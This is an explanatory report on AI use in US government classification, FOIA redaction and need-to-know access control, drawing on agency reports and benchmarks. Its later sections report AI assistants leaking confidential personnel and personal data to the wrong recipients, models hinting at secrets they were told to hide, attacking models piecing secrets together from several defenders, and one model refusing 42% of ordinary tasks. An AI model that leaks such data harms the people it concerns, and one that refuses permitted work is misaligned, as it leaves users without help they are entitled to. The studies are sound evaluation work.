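The 80% is a share of cables and may overstate the hours saved, since the remaining 20% were presumably the hardest to judge. Stehle and colleagues also compare the new process with the time it would take to read every cable, which the old team usually hadn't managed to do. Charlston's more cautious estimate, in October 2023, was a labour saving of over 60% after counting the data scientists' time. The annual review now takes 20 weeks. Officials forecast modest savings of almost $8 million over ten years, but the volume of cables will soon be far too large for the old team to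 handle.

The department also began publishing cables from the project in late 2023, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024). Historians can read them online before the National Archives receives the originals.

Progress after that was slower. In October 2023 the department was considering using the model on email, Federal News Network reported. Emails have no standard format and can carry almost any kind of attachment, and Stein expected the cable model to break down on them. In 2024 the department used the model on cables from 1999. In March 2025 it was still only exploring its use on other types of record, according to the State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025), which gives no accuracy figures for the 1999 cables.

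No outside evaluation of the project appears to be public either. In January 2025 the journalist Dillon Bergin requested the department's safety assessments and internal audits of its AI programmes, and the department eventually closed the request. His correspondence is in *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*. Everything known about the model's accuracy therefore comes from the people who built or managed it, though they published enough detail for others to find the weaknesses in their figures.

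### Redacting records for FOIA requests

Answering a FOIA request is harder than sorting cables, because the reviewer must decide which words to remove and which of nine exemptions justifies each removal. In 2023 Stein said the department's technology wasn't ready for this. It could find names, email accounts and some other private data, but it couldn't judge whether releasing internal advice would cause foreseeable harm. The department instead built a tool that matches new requests with similar past cases and records it has already released. A bad match might waste an analyst's time but wouldn't expose a secret.

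By late 2026 other agencies were trying to automate redaction itself. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation into their plans, published on 26 September. Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a tool from Google, the Interior Department was using Microsoft's tools, and the Justice Department was using Veritone's. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was developing its own tool, called FRED, with a contractor the *Post* did not name. Employees still reviewed the tools' recommendations. David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, warned that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

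HHS has published the most detail. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reported in November that the department was testing AI on requests. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes a system the department calls "Super Intelligence", which proposes redactions and gives a reason for each decision. In one test, it processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page.

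HHS reports an error rate below 5% but doesn't say what counts as an error. If it means the share of redactions that were wrong, a rate of 4% would be almost 6,000 mistakes in that one test. HHS adds that on the pages people checked, the system hadn't left "a single name, personal address, or identifying number" unredacted. But a system that blacked out every word would achieve the same result, and HHS gives no figure for needless redactions, such as removing the name of a senior official who signed a decision.

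The eight hours also exclude the time analysts spend checking the system's work. HHS says its analysts review and approve every suggestion. If an analyst spent five seconds on each of the 148,813 redactions, the review would take more than 200 hours, or over five working weeks. An analyst who approved whole pages at a time would finish much sooner but catch fewer mistakes. Outsiders can't judge whether the system saves time without losing accuracy unless HHS publishes how long the analysts took and how many suggestions they changed.

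The Department of Homeland Security received more than a million Freedom of Information Act requests in fiscal 2025 and plans to use a tool that finds and redacts sensitive content. It hadn't deployed the tool when FedScoop published *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, predicted that a tool trained on the department's past responses would repeat their needless redactions. A language model that follows written instructions might avoid that problem, but it could still withhold too much for other reasons, as the commercial models did on invented documents.

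Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, already uses document-review software called RelativityOne. One feature learns from reviewers' decisions and can then automatically tag documents as relevant or irrelevant to a request. Relevance is a different question from sensitivity, but a mistake about either can keep information from the requester. If the software wrongly tags a document as irrelevant, the requester may never learn that it exists, whereas a redaction at least shows that something is missing and can be appealed.

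Agencies have reason to want help with FOIA requests. The public made a record 1.7 million of them in the last fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The Office of Government Information Services' *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* found that the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell by 16% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while backlogs grew by 27%.

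The same shortage makes human review a weaker safeguard. An office that buys a redaction tool because it has lost a sixth of its staff will have fewer people to check the tool's work, and they will be under pressure to approve its suggestions quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute article, the lawyer Adam Marshall suggests deciding where to use AI by how much harm a mistake could do. He would start with tasks such as acknowledging requests and removing duplicate documents, where AI does well and errors matter little. He places the decisions at the core of FOIA among the riskiest uses. The State Department's matching tool fits this advice much better than the HHS system does.

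### The Kennedy files

A 2025 release shows how easily people can confuse two kinds of sensitivity. That March, the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, after President Trump said he wanted nothing redacted. The pages included the Social Security numbers of former congressional staff and other people, some of them still alive.

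In June the Associated Press reported a speech by Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. She said AI tools had scanned the files on the killings of John F. Kennedy and his brother Robert for anything that should remain classified. She said this was much faster than having people read the files, but she did not give an error rate.

Gabbard described a search for classified information, and Social Security numbers aren't classified. A tool could have done exactly what officials asked without flagging any of them, so their publication doesn't show that AI leaked them. A simple pattern search would have found many of the numbers, at least where the scanned text was legible. Either nobody ran one, or officials published the pages despite the results. In both cases, a more capable model would have made no difference unless somebody had asked it to look for personal data and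 then acted on what it found.

### The Pentagon's plan for classification

The State Department and the FOIA offices use AI on existing records, but the Pentagon wants to use it when officials first decide what is secret. On 28 August 2026 the US Air Force asked companies for information about building an Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. It gave them a week to reply. The system would manage the whole process that Obama's order sets out, along with the Pentagon's own policies and its digital classification guides. The Air Force mainly argued that manual classification was preventing the military from sharing data as fast as joint operations required.

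In the notice, the Air Force also said that hundreds of officials with original classification authority were working with outdated software, which led to old guidance, high error rates and frequent overclassification. It said the Pentagon also had a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The Air Force made these claims to support a purchase, but auditors and critics have found similar problems with guidance and overclassification elsewhere.

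*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot in a memo on 5 October. Within six months, the department is to begin a small-scale deployment of ACME, which the memo described as a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force had created. The Air Force's top civilian official is in charge of the deployment. Less than six weeks before the memo, the Air Force was still asking companies what they could offer, so it is unclear how much of the system already exists. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

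If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. It might be a searchable register of decisions that authorised officials have made, with AI to help people find the entry that applies to a new document. This would address some of the problems with today's guides. Or the AI might itself propose or make the original decisions, which raises the question of who has the legal power to classify. The word "reference" suggests a register, but the memo's phrase "automated security classification capability" suggests that the AI would do more than help people find entries.

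Even a register would carry a risk, because so many documents depend on each original decision. If the AI wrote a rule too broadly in the only authoritative reference, staff across the department would apply it immediately, with no competing guide to reveal the mistake. Officials could also correct the mistake more quickly, since they would need to change only one entry, but they would still have to find and re-mark the documents already produced under the bad rule.

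Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that the Pentagon was right to worry about overclassification and about offices not sharing information. He thought automation could help with both, and that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He worried that, with the rest, an automated system could misclassify secrets faster than people do and share them before anyone noticed. Faster sharing might also send more information to allies with weaker computer security, from whom an adversary could steal it. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed.

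Wallin also pointed out that an adversary can combine several declassified facts to work out one that is still secret. Releasing documents faster gives the adversary more facts to combine. A test that scores each document separately, as the State Department's did, would not detect this risk, because each release could look correct on its own.

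## Can a model judge what is not written in the document?

A model often can't judge how sensitive a document is from the text alone, because the harm a sentence could do depends on outside facts, such as what the public already knows or how a foreign government would react. An agency can supply some of these facts, and a model can search far more old releases than a person could read. But other facts are unwritten and known only to officials who work on the subject.

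How sensitive a sentence is can depend on facts it doesn't state. An embassy cable might say, "The ship reaches the port on Tuesday." If the port publishes its timetable, the sentence is harmless. If the US Navy plans to board the ship, releasing the sentence could ruin the operation, though a week later it may not matter. If only one clerk had seen the schedule, the sentence points to the clerk as a source. If the ship is carrying weapons that the host government denies buying, that government may retaliate over the release.

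The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar example in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). It warned that revealing the CIA's subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal could stop the agency from exploiting the journal as a source. A university library's subscription to the same journal would not be sensitive.

Outside facts can also favour release. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy published sensitive intelligence about Soviet missile sites to justify his response. A model given only the intelligence reports would have had good reason to keep them secret.

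Archivists have made the same point about records in general. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) reports that Moss and others argued in 2017 that a document's sensitivity depends on how people produced it and how they use it, as well as on its subject.

### Missing facts

Suppose that under the agency's classification guide, a ship's arrival time is Secret if the Navy plans to board the ship, and stays Secret until the boarding is over. A model with that entry can at least identify that it needs to check whether the Navy planned to board this ship. If it can also search the Navy's records, it might find the plan and a report that the boarding took place on 3 May. It could then recommend release and cite both records. But if the search finds nothing, a plan may still exist on a network the model can't reach, so the model should refer the question to the Navy instead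 of guessing.

Some new tools work from written rules. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a small language model, trained on synthetic redaction rules, that returns a redacted document and a trace of the rules it applied. A reviewer could see from the trace that the model had applied the boarding rule, but would still have to find out whether a boarding had taken place.

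Searching the web would help a model establish what is already public, but the searches could reveal sensitive information. The justices in *Sims* noted that the CIA's inquiries can show adversaries what interests it, and a burst of queries about one ship might do the same. An agency could avoid this risk by searching a stored copy of public sources on its own network, though the copy would lack the latest news.

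Guides have gaps, and some conflict with what officials say the rules mean. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) describes a newspaper reporter's request for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The Army replied that this covered only the raw data, and a district court ordered it to release the ratings. In 1982 an appeals court reversed that decision, relying partly on three generals who swore that the Army had always considered the information classified. A model that had only the regulation would probably have agreed with the district court.

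Other guides are secret. Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, quoted an Energy Department rule but couldn't cite a source for it, because every guide that contained it was classified or restricted. If a model uses such a guide, its answers may need protection too.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether models can keep information out of their writing. They gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but the stories' settings and imagery hinted at it. In a two-way test, a second model identified the word up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When told more firmly to hide the word, some models stayed so far from it that the avoidance became a clue.

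Short jokes did not reveal the secret, because the models produced the same few jokes whatever the secret was. This suggests that an agency should give requesters a standard exemption code and show the model's written reasons only to cleared reviewers. Human explanations carry a similar risk; the U.S. Supreme Court thought that merely explaining why information must stay secret could help a foreign intelligence service.

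An official who works on the subject can usually supply missing facts better than a model can. The embassy officer in the earlier example was in the room when the minister spoke, and the Navy's planner doesn't need to search for the boarding plan. A reviewer who opens the cable 25 years later has a much smaller advantage. They can call a former colleague, but a model with access to the right archive might find the boarding report sooner.

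### Harmless facts that combine

A model can have every relevant fact about one document and still miss what it reveals when combined with another. Obama allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items don't reveal and that meets the usual tests for classification.

Suppose three facts about the airfield negotiations become public:

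- In one declassified cable, the ambassador mentions that the embassy's source sat on the host government's lease committee, which had six publicly known members.
- In another, the ambassador postpones a meeting with the same source, who is at a trade conference in Geneva.
- The conference organisers published a list of all 300 delegates.

The first fact leaves six possible sources, and the other two leave 300. Only the deputy foreign minister is on both lists, so readers now know who the source was. A reviewer who read either cable alone might have seen no reason to withhold it.

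Quist opposed classifying compilations of this kind. He argued that if the pieces are public, an adversary can collect them without seeing the government's compilation, so an agency should instead protect at least one key piece. Here, the agency could remove "in Geneva" from the second cable and release everything else.

Quist also argued that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so any number of them together do no damage either. The Geneva example shows why this argument fails for items judged separately, since each cable looks harmless but the two together expose a source. Quist would answer that somebody had wrongly judged one of the cables harmless. He wanted officials to assume that every reader is an expert who has seen all the related information already released.

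Protecting a key piece is usually better because it leaves more for the public to read, but someone has to notice the connection before the last piece comes out. If the agency released the Geneva cable ten years ago, it now has to protect the reference to the committee instead. Quist also thought that marking paragraphs separately could lead officials to overlook connections between them, and a tool that judges one sentence at a time has the same weakness.

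Private information can leak in this way too. The Department of Justice described a 1982 district court ruling on records of the total quantities of prescription drugs that the office of Congress's physician had dispensed. The records named no patients, but the court decided that someone who knew what the drugs treated could learn intimate details of the patients' care. The case was on appeal when the Department described it.

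### The mosaic theory in court

Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. *Sims* concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1966. Two people requested the names of the researchers and their institutions. The CIA named the 59 of 80 institutions that agreed to be identified, and withheld the rest along with the researchers' names. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency because someone familiar with the project could often work out who the researchers were from where they worked. The ruling rested on a 1947 law protecting intelligence sources, not on the compilation rule, but the reasoning is much the same.

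The justices also said that courts should give great deference to the CIA director's decisions, because he was familiar with the whole picture and judges were not. That makes the theory very hard to challenge. Almost any fact might help someone who already knows certain other facts, so an agency could use the argument to withhold nearly anything. A requester can't prove that no foreign intelligence service knows those other facts.

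*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) accepted that insignificant facts can become significant when combined, but distinguished this from the government's use of the theory as a legal argument. David Pozen made a similar criticism in a 2005 law review note (abstract in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*). He considered the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies had used it more aggressively since the attacks of 11 September 2001, sometimes making claims that nobody could disprove. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

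Judges could examine an agency's claim more closely if the agency had to tell them, in private if necessary, which secret would come out and which pieces of information lead to it. For the Geneva cable, that explanation would take three sentences. An agency that can say only that the information might be useful to somebody has a much weaker case.

### What models can piece together

Klein feared that language models would make mosaics much easier to assemble. A foreign service has a limited number of analysts who know the United States well, but a model could search every American release at once. It might also detect habits in how officials write about a programme or redact its documents. Two versions of the same document with different redactions, such as the two releases of the Pinochet sketch, would be the most useful material, because an adversary could check a model's guesses about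 the first against the second.

Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, raised the same concern about FOIA in a thesis on how AI can combine separate releases to reveal sensitive information, according to HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*.

Experiments on invented data give some support to this fear. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided private facts among several models in 119 scenarios. One model might hold customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An attacking model queried each in turn. The answers might show, for example, that a man with no diagnosed heart condition had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and the attacking model could infer that he was worried about his heart.

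When the defending models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoned step by step before answering, they blocked only 31–39% of the sensitive queries. When Patil and colleagues had them consider what the questioner might be trying to work out, they blocked 89–97%, but their success on harmless tasks fell from 65–76% to 53–62%. The models balanced the two better when they shared their records of past questions and each had a veto, blocking 86–90% of sensitive queries and succeeding on 66–70% of harmless tasks.

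Patil and colleagues gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, a correct plan for finding each secret, so the results are closer to a worst case. With the stronger defences, the models also had a list of sensitive items and a history of earlier questions, so better reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. A model that reviews documents for release would likewise need a record of what the agency has already released.

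In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) found that models' success at inferring secrets can be misleading. He created public records for 16 invented companies and wrote 128 questions about hidden facts, such as pending deals and suppliers. Six systems, including four language models, tried to answer them, and for 56 of the questions, none ever gave the correct answer. Always giving the most common answer would have been right in 479 of 1,842 cases (26%), and such guesses accounted for most of each system's score.

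The answers that the language models supported with a quotation were correct 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. A foreign analyst would therefore have to check the answers, as Klein expected. Still, results from invented companies are weak evidence about governments, and an intelligence service could combine stolen documents with the public record.

Al Ameen also tried replacing revealing statements with vaguer but true ones. None of the four language models could then work out any fact that depended on a single document, and by his measure, the method required 40% less editing than deletion. In the ambassador's cable, "travelling" could replace "in Geneva". Finding the phrases to change is harder. According to *RedacBench*, a 2026 test of AI redaction, existing methods often leave sensitive meaning in the text or remove too much.

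Models could also help courts and agencies test mosaic claims. Suppose an agency gives a model everything already public about the airfield and asks it 100 times to name the source. Guessing at random among the six committee members would be right about 17 times. If the model names the deputy minister 20 times without the Geneva cable and 90 times with it, the agency has good evidence for withholding the phrase. If the count rises only from 20 to 21, the claim looks weak.

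Long before language models, the FBI tried a similar test called "Operation Mosaic," which examined seemingly innocuous FOIA releases. The federal appeals judge Williams later recalled that the FBI's director, William Webster, had described it in 1982. A modern test would be much cheaper, but an agency can't be sure which documents an adversary has or how good the adversary's next model will be. Klein thought simulated attacks could provide only limited assurance.

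A model is probably better than a human reviewer at finding possible combinations, because nobody can remember tens of thousands of releases. A specialist is better at deciding which combinations matter, because that requires a sense of what the adversary already has and how much harm the combined information would do.

### When the right answer changes

For several years the Pentagon issued lists of the unclassified titles of its research reports. It then began classifying the lists because it believed they revealed the direction of its research. Quist reported that in a 1976 case a court ordered the Pentagon to release the unclassified titles. A model trained on past decisions would have been out of date after each change, first releasing lists that the Pentagon had started to protect and later withholding titles that the court had ordered released.

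Developers call this problem drift. Sometimes new documents concern subjects that the training documents barely mention, and sometimes the right decision about a familiar subject has changed.

A simple classifier can be confidently wrong about a new subject. The name of a new weapon has no weight in its score, so the score depends on the ordinary words around the name. Among cables that reviewers nearly always release, those words will usually favour release. A language model might recognise from the context that the name refers to a weapon. But its training also stopped at some date, so it has no information about later events unless somebody supplies it.

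Retraining a model on recent decisions, as the State Department did between rounds of its cable review, can help, but a few new examples may not be enough. Suppose officials withheld 400 old documents about the airfield rent. The two governments then settle the dispute, and reviewers release the next 20. If the developer just adds these to the training set, 95% of the examples are still labelled "withhold". The developer has to remove or relabel the old examples, or give the new ones more weight.

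A language model that follows a written guide is easier to correct, because an agency can change one entry and the model will apply it to the next document. Obama required agencies to review their guides periodically with subject experts and an up-to-date assessment of the likely damage from disclosure. Agencies must also add new original classification decisions to their guides promptly. But until somebody notices that an entry is out of date and rewrites it, the model will keep applying the old rule.

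Missing a newly sensitive subject is usually the worse mistake, because a release is hard to undo. An agency can reclassify information after an authorised release only if its head personally approves the decision in writing, document by document, and the agency can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Such a recovery will rarely be possible once people have copied a file from a website.

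Training a model on past decisions can also give those decisions more authority than they have in law. In *Sims*, the CIA director had decided in 1978 to name the institutions that consented. The court said this didn't bind his successors, who might face different circumstances. A model trained on his decisions would tend to repeat them until someone retrained it or gave it new instructions.

Officials who follow a subject every day are better placed than a model to notice that it has become sensitive or stopped being sensitive, because they read the news and talk to their foreign counterparts. They are less reliable at applying a change everywhere, since some don't know their agency has a classification guide. Once an official has updated the guide, a model could also search the files the agency is still withholding and list those that no longer qualify. Obama's order requires agencies to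 declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standards for classification.

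## Can a model decide whether a particular person needs a document?

A language model can help work out how much of a file a colleague needs, but published tests give little reason to let it control who sees the file. When researchers gave models confidential records and told them who was entitled to see what, the models often revealed information to the wrong people. Ordinary access-control software applies a rule the same way every time, but it can only enforce the permissions somebody has set, and these are often too broad. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so the best current ones may do better.

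### How organisations control access now

*LLMAC*, a 2026 proposal for access control by language model, compares three existing methods, and most organisations use some mix of them. With an access list, the owner of a file names the people who can open it. This is flexible, but owners apply different standards and forget to remove colleagues who have moved on. With role-based access, an administrator gives permissions to a job, such as political officer, and everyone in that job gets them. This is simple until exceptions leave the organisation with hundreds of slightly different roles.

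Attribute-based access checks facts about the person, the file and the circumstances. An embassy could limit its airfield folder to American citizens who have a Secret clearance, belong to the airfield project and are using an approved network. Project membership is a rough substitute for needing to know, and it only works if somebody keeps the member list up to date.

The person who holds the document usually makes the decisions these rules leave open, and can ask a colleague what the information is for.

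Fixed rules handle purpose, urgency and quantity badly. If a rule opens the embassy memo to everyone on the airfield project, a member who is only collecting anecdotes for a memoir can read it too. Or suppose the duty officer needs to reach the embassy driver at three in the morning after a road accident. The driver's mobile number is in the memo, which she isn't allowed to open. An emergency override would let her in, but it would also show her the minister's confidential remark and the driver's medical news. If she rang the memo's author, he could read out just the number.

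A language model could do something similar, because it can read her explanation and pick out the one line she needs. *LLMAC* (2026) suggests using a model as a single decision layer that combines all three methods.

### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance and an account on the Pentagon's top-secret network. The FBI arrested him in April 2023 on suspicion of posting secrets in an online chat group, and he later pleaded guilty.

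The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) traced part of the problem to some staff's belief that anyone with a clearance and an account could read whatever they found on the network. Technicians need access to a system to maintain it, but they don't need to read the intelligence stored there. The unit added to the confusion by encouraging its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered.

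Human judgment failed as well. Four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023, colleagues noticed Teixeira viewing or discussing intelligence he didn't need. His superiors twice ordered him to stop. Colleagues once saw him copying something onto a sticky note and told him to shred it, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he shredded it. Three people who knew they had to report such behaviour to security officials deliberately held back the full details. Nobody monitored what the night shift printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Defense One (2023).

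Very little of this required subtle judgment about who needed which documents. If technicians' accounts had let them maintain the network without opening the intelligence stored on it, Teixeira could probably have read far less. The case supports tightening ordinary permissions more than it supports having an AI decide who gets access.

The Air Force Inspector General also found a gap in the rules. Most make the person who grants access responsible for need-to-know, but often nobody grants access when anyone with an account can search a network. The rules for the most sensitive intelligence also forbid people to acquire information that isn't essential to their duties. An AI assistant that searches for its users would widen the gap, because a curious employee would no longer need to know where to look.

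### Two ways to build an office assistant

A typical AI office assistant is a language model connected to a search engine. When an employee asks a question, the search engine finds passages in emails, reports and chats that seem relevant. The software gives the model the question and these passages, and the model writes an answer using the passages.

Suppose a visa officer with no permission to open the airfield memo asks what rent the host government would accept. A "filter-first" assistant would handle her question like this:

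1. The login system identifies the officer.
2. Ordinary software looks up which files her account can open.
3. The search covers only those files, so it doesn't find the memo.
4. The model receives what the search found and answers with the government's published position.

A "full-access" assistant leaves the decision to the model:

1. The login system identifies the officer and gives the model her name and role.
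2. The search covers every file and finds the memo.
3. The model receives the memo and the access rules.
4. The model works out whether she is entitled to the information, then answers or refuses.

If the full-access model misapplies a rule, the officer learns the minister's secret. Every other file in the collection is at risk in the same way, since any of them may end up in the model's input. Even a refusal such as "I can't discuss the minister's private offer" reveals that he made one. If a filter-first model makes the same mistake, it can reveal only what the officer could have opened herself. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) argues that AI agents that remember past conversations should work in the same order, with software authorising access before any text reaches the model.

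But a filter-first assistant depends on permissions being set correctly. If somebody saved the memo in a folder that the whole embassy can open, the assistant will quote it to anyone there who asks a relevant question. The filtering software can also fail, as happened with the rule meant to keep Copilot out of confidential emails. Engineers can usually reproduce and fix a fault like that, whereas a model's mistake may not happen again when they test it.

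The best argument for letting a model see more than the user can is that many files mix sensitive and harmless material. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) describe a personnel file with general job descriptions and performance reports from several departments. A manager should see the reports on her own staff and nobody else's. Blocking the whole file would hide the job descriptions from her, and opening it would expose the other reports. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar want models to apply access rules themselves, in addition to ordinary controls. Software can also solve part of this problem by splitting a file and giving each paragraph its own permissions, provided somebody sets them correctly.

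### Can a model follow access rules?

Fazlija and colleagues built a test around the employee records of an invented company. The model receives the record that the user is asking about, five other employees' records, and the access rules. Under these rules, only the employee, their supervisor and the human resources department may see an employee's data. This is close to need-to-know, but the model doesn't have to do the hard part, which is deciding who is entitled to what, because the rules already settle it.

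In a follow-up, *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) put 10,500 questions to a set of mostly small models. Half came from people entitled to an answer and half from people who weren't. The table shows the share that each of five of the models handled correctly, with supervisors' requests shown separately.

| Model | Proper requests | Supervisors' requests | Improper requests |
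|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 84% | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 92% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 97% | 85% | 29% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B, with extra training | 97% | 89% | 57% |

Some failures on improper requests were formatting errors, not leaks, but the published totals imply that GPT-5 nano gave away data in about 43% of them. Larger models may be more reliable, although Grok-2, a much larger model and the best in the 2025 study, did only about as well overall as the retrained Qwen. Users can also misstate their role or purpose, and no model in the follow-up handled a quarter of such requests correctly without extra training.

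The extra training used about 31,000 correct answers from the earlier study. It made Qwen much better at refusing but also more likely to turn away or mishandle supervisors, and Qwen's score on a general reasoning test fell from 77% to 68%.

Fazlija and colleagues also proved that no access system can stop people guessing from facts they are entitled to see. They measure a guesser's advantage as (p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G), where p is the chance of guessing correctly and G is the number of possible answers. With four equally common salary bands, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If knowing a colleague's job title raises this to 70%, the advantage is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60% of the way from blind guessing to certainty. The assistant hasn't broken any rule in this case, so a fair test should count only how much the assistant improves such guesses.

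Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tried separating the access decision from the answer. Their models had to turn questions into database queries, and refuse if a query needed a table or column that the user's role didn't allow them to see. They compared a single model doing both jobs with a pair in which one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the permissions. Adding the checker raised the share of forbidden questions that GPT-4o-mini refused from 71% to 86% on one collection of databases, and from 76% to 95% on another. On the second collection, though, more than a fifth of the refusals with the checker blocked legitimate questions.

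An ordinary program produced the correct answers for this test by comparing each query with the user's permissions. Where the rules are that explicit, an organisation can just run the program, and a model can only add errors. A model is worth considering when the decision depends on purpose, urgency or how much of a file someone needs.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, that deals with such decisions. On her account, privacy means that information moves according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions attached to sharing it.

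Suppose the embassy driver tells the personnel office about his surgery so that it can arrange sick leave. He is both the subject and the sender, the office is the recipient, the information is medical, and the condition is that the office uses it only for his leave. If the office passes the same fact to the host government, it violates his privacy.

Need-to-know, like contextual integrity, depends on the recipient and the purpose, so tests of contextual integrity are some evidence of whether a model can judge need-to-know. But it can be appropriate to share information with people who don't need it. The driver's friends at work might reasonably hear that he is recovering, though none of them needs this to do their job. And a project member may need a colleague's salary for a budget even though the colleague would rather keep it private.

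The 2023 paper *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* introduced an early test, ConfAIde. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time on this test, according to the summary in *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, PrivacyLens extended this kind of test to models that act for a user, for example by sending emails. Both tests used simple cases, typically with one secret to protect, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

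### Assistants at work

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the contextual integrity test most directly relevant to need-to-know. It tested nine models on 125 invented office tasks, such as writing to a boss, a subordinate, a colleague or an outside client. For each task, the model could find four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't get. The table covers five of the nine models.

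| Model | Sensitive items leaked | Tasks with at least one leak | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 21% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 28% | 93% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15% | 31% | 96% |
| Grok-3 | 27% | 51% | 95% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out almost half of what recipients needed. Models that passed on more useful information tended to leak more. But the link is only moderate, and GPT-5 was nearly as helpful as Grok-3 with less than half the leaks.

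The models leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates. One mistake was revealing a walk-away price during a negotiation, almost exactly the secret in the embassy memo. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the small versions missed sensitive details in long documents and that the large ones followed the user's request more readily.

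Ordinary instructions that a hurried employee could easily give made the problem worse. When users told GPT-5 to be thorough, it leaked more. When they also listed useful sources without first removing the sensitive ones, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled, and GPT-5 passed on less of what the recipient needed.

GPT-5.2 wrote the scenarios and scored the answers. Human annotators agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the labels for what was needed or sensitive, and with 83% to 91% of the scores. That agreement is high enough to compare Grok-3 with GPT-5, but differences of two or three points between models may not be real.

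In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 newer models, mostly on personal information. Each model had access to an invented user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps, and had to write something for a particular recipient. On average, the models disclosed something inappropriate in 68% of the 117 scenarios. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios in which other models leaked, so this figure is weak evidence of how often models leak in everyday use.

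The results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of scenarios and included everything the recipient needed in 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98% and included everything needed in 97%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 19%, partly because it refused 42% of the tasks. It leaked in 32% of the tasks it attempted.

Even Opus did worse when it had to operate the apps itself, leaking in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output. In one, the user asked it to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all 12, including errands involving the vet and the dry-cleaner. That was a lapse of personal privacy. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly failed to apply need-to-know when it put confidential personnel information about three employees into a status update for one of the user's peers.

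### What caution costs

In the office tasks, a general warning to withhold sensitive information cut the share of GPT-5's tasks with a leak from 28% to 21%, but it also cut the share of needed items GPT-5 passed on from 93% to 81%. A more specific prompt asked it to consider the sender, the recipient and whether each item was appropriate. This reduced leaks about as much, to 22%, and GPT-5 passed on more of the needed items, at 85%.

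Goel and Gurevych got better results with a similar idea. They told three models to name the recipient and say what would be appropriate for that person before writing anything. Leaks in the tasks the models attempted fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of tasks in which they included everything needed rose from 63% to 86%. One of the three, GPT-5.4, had been refusing many tasks, and working out what it could properly share may have led it to answer more of them. In the office tasks, GPT-5 was already passing on nearly everything useful, so it had little to gain.

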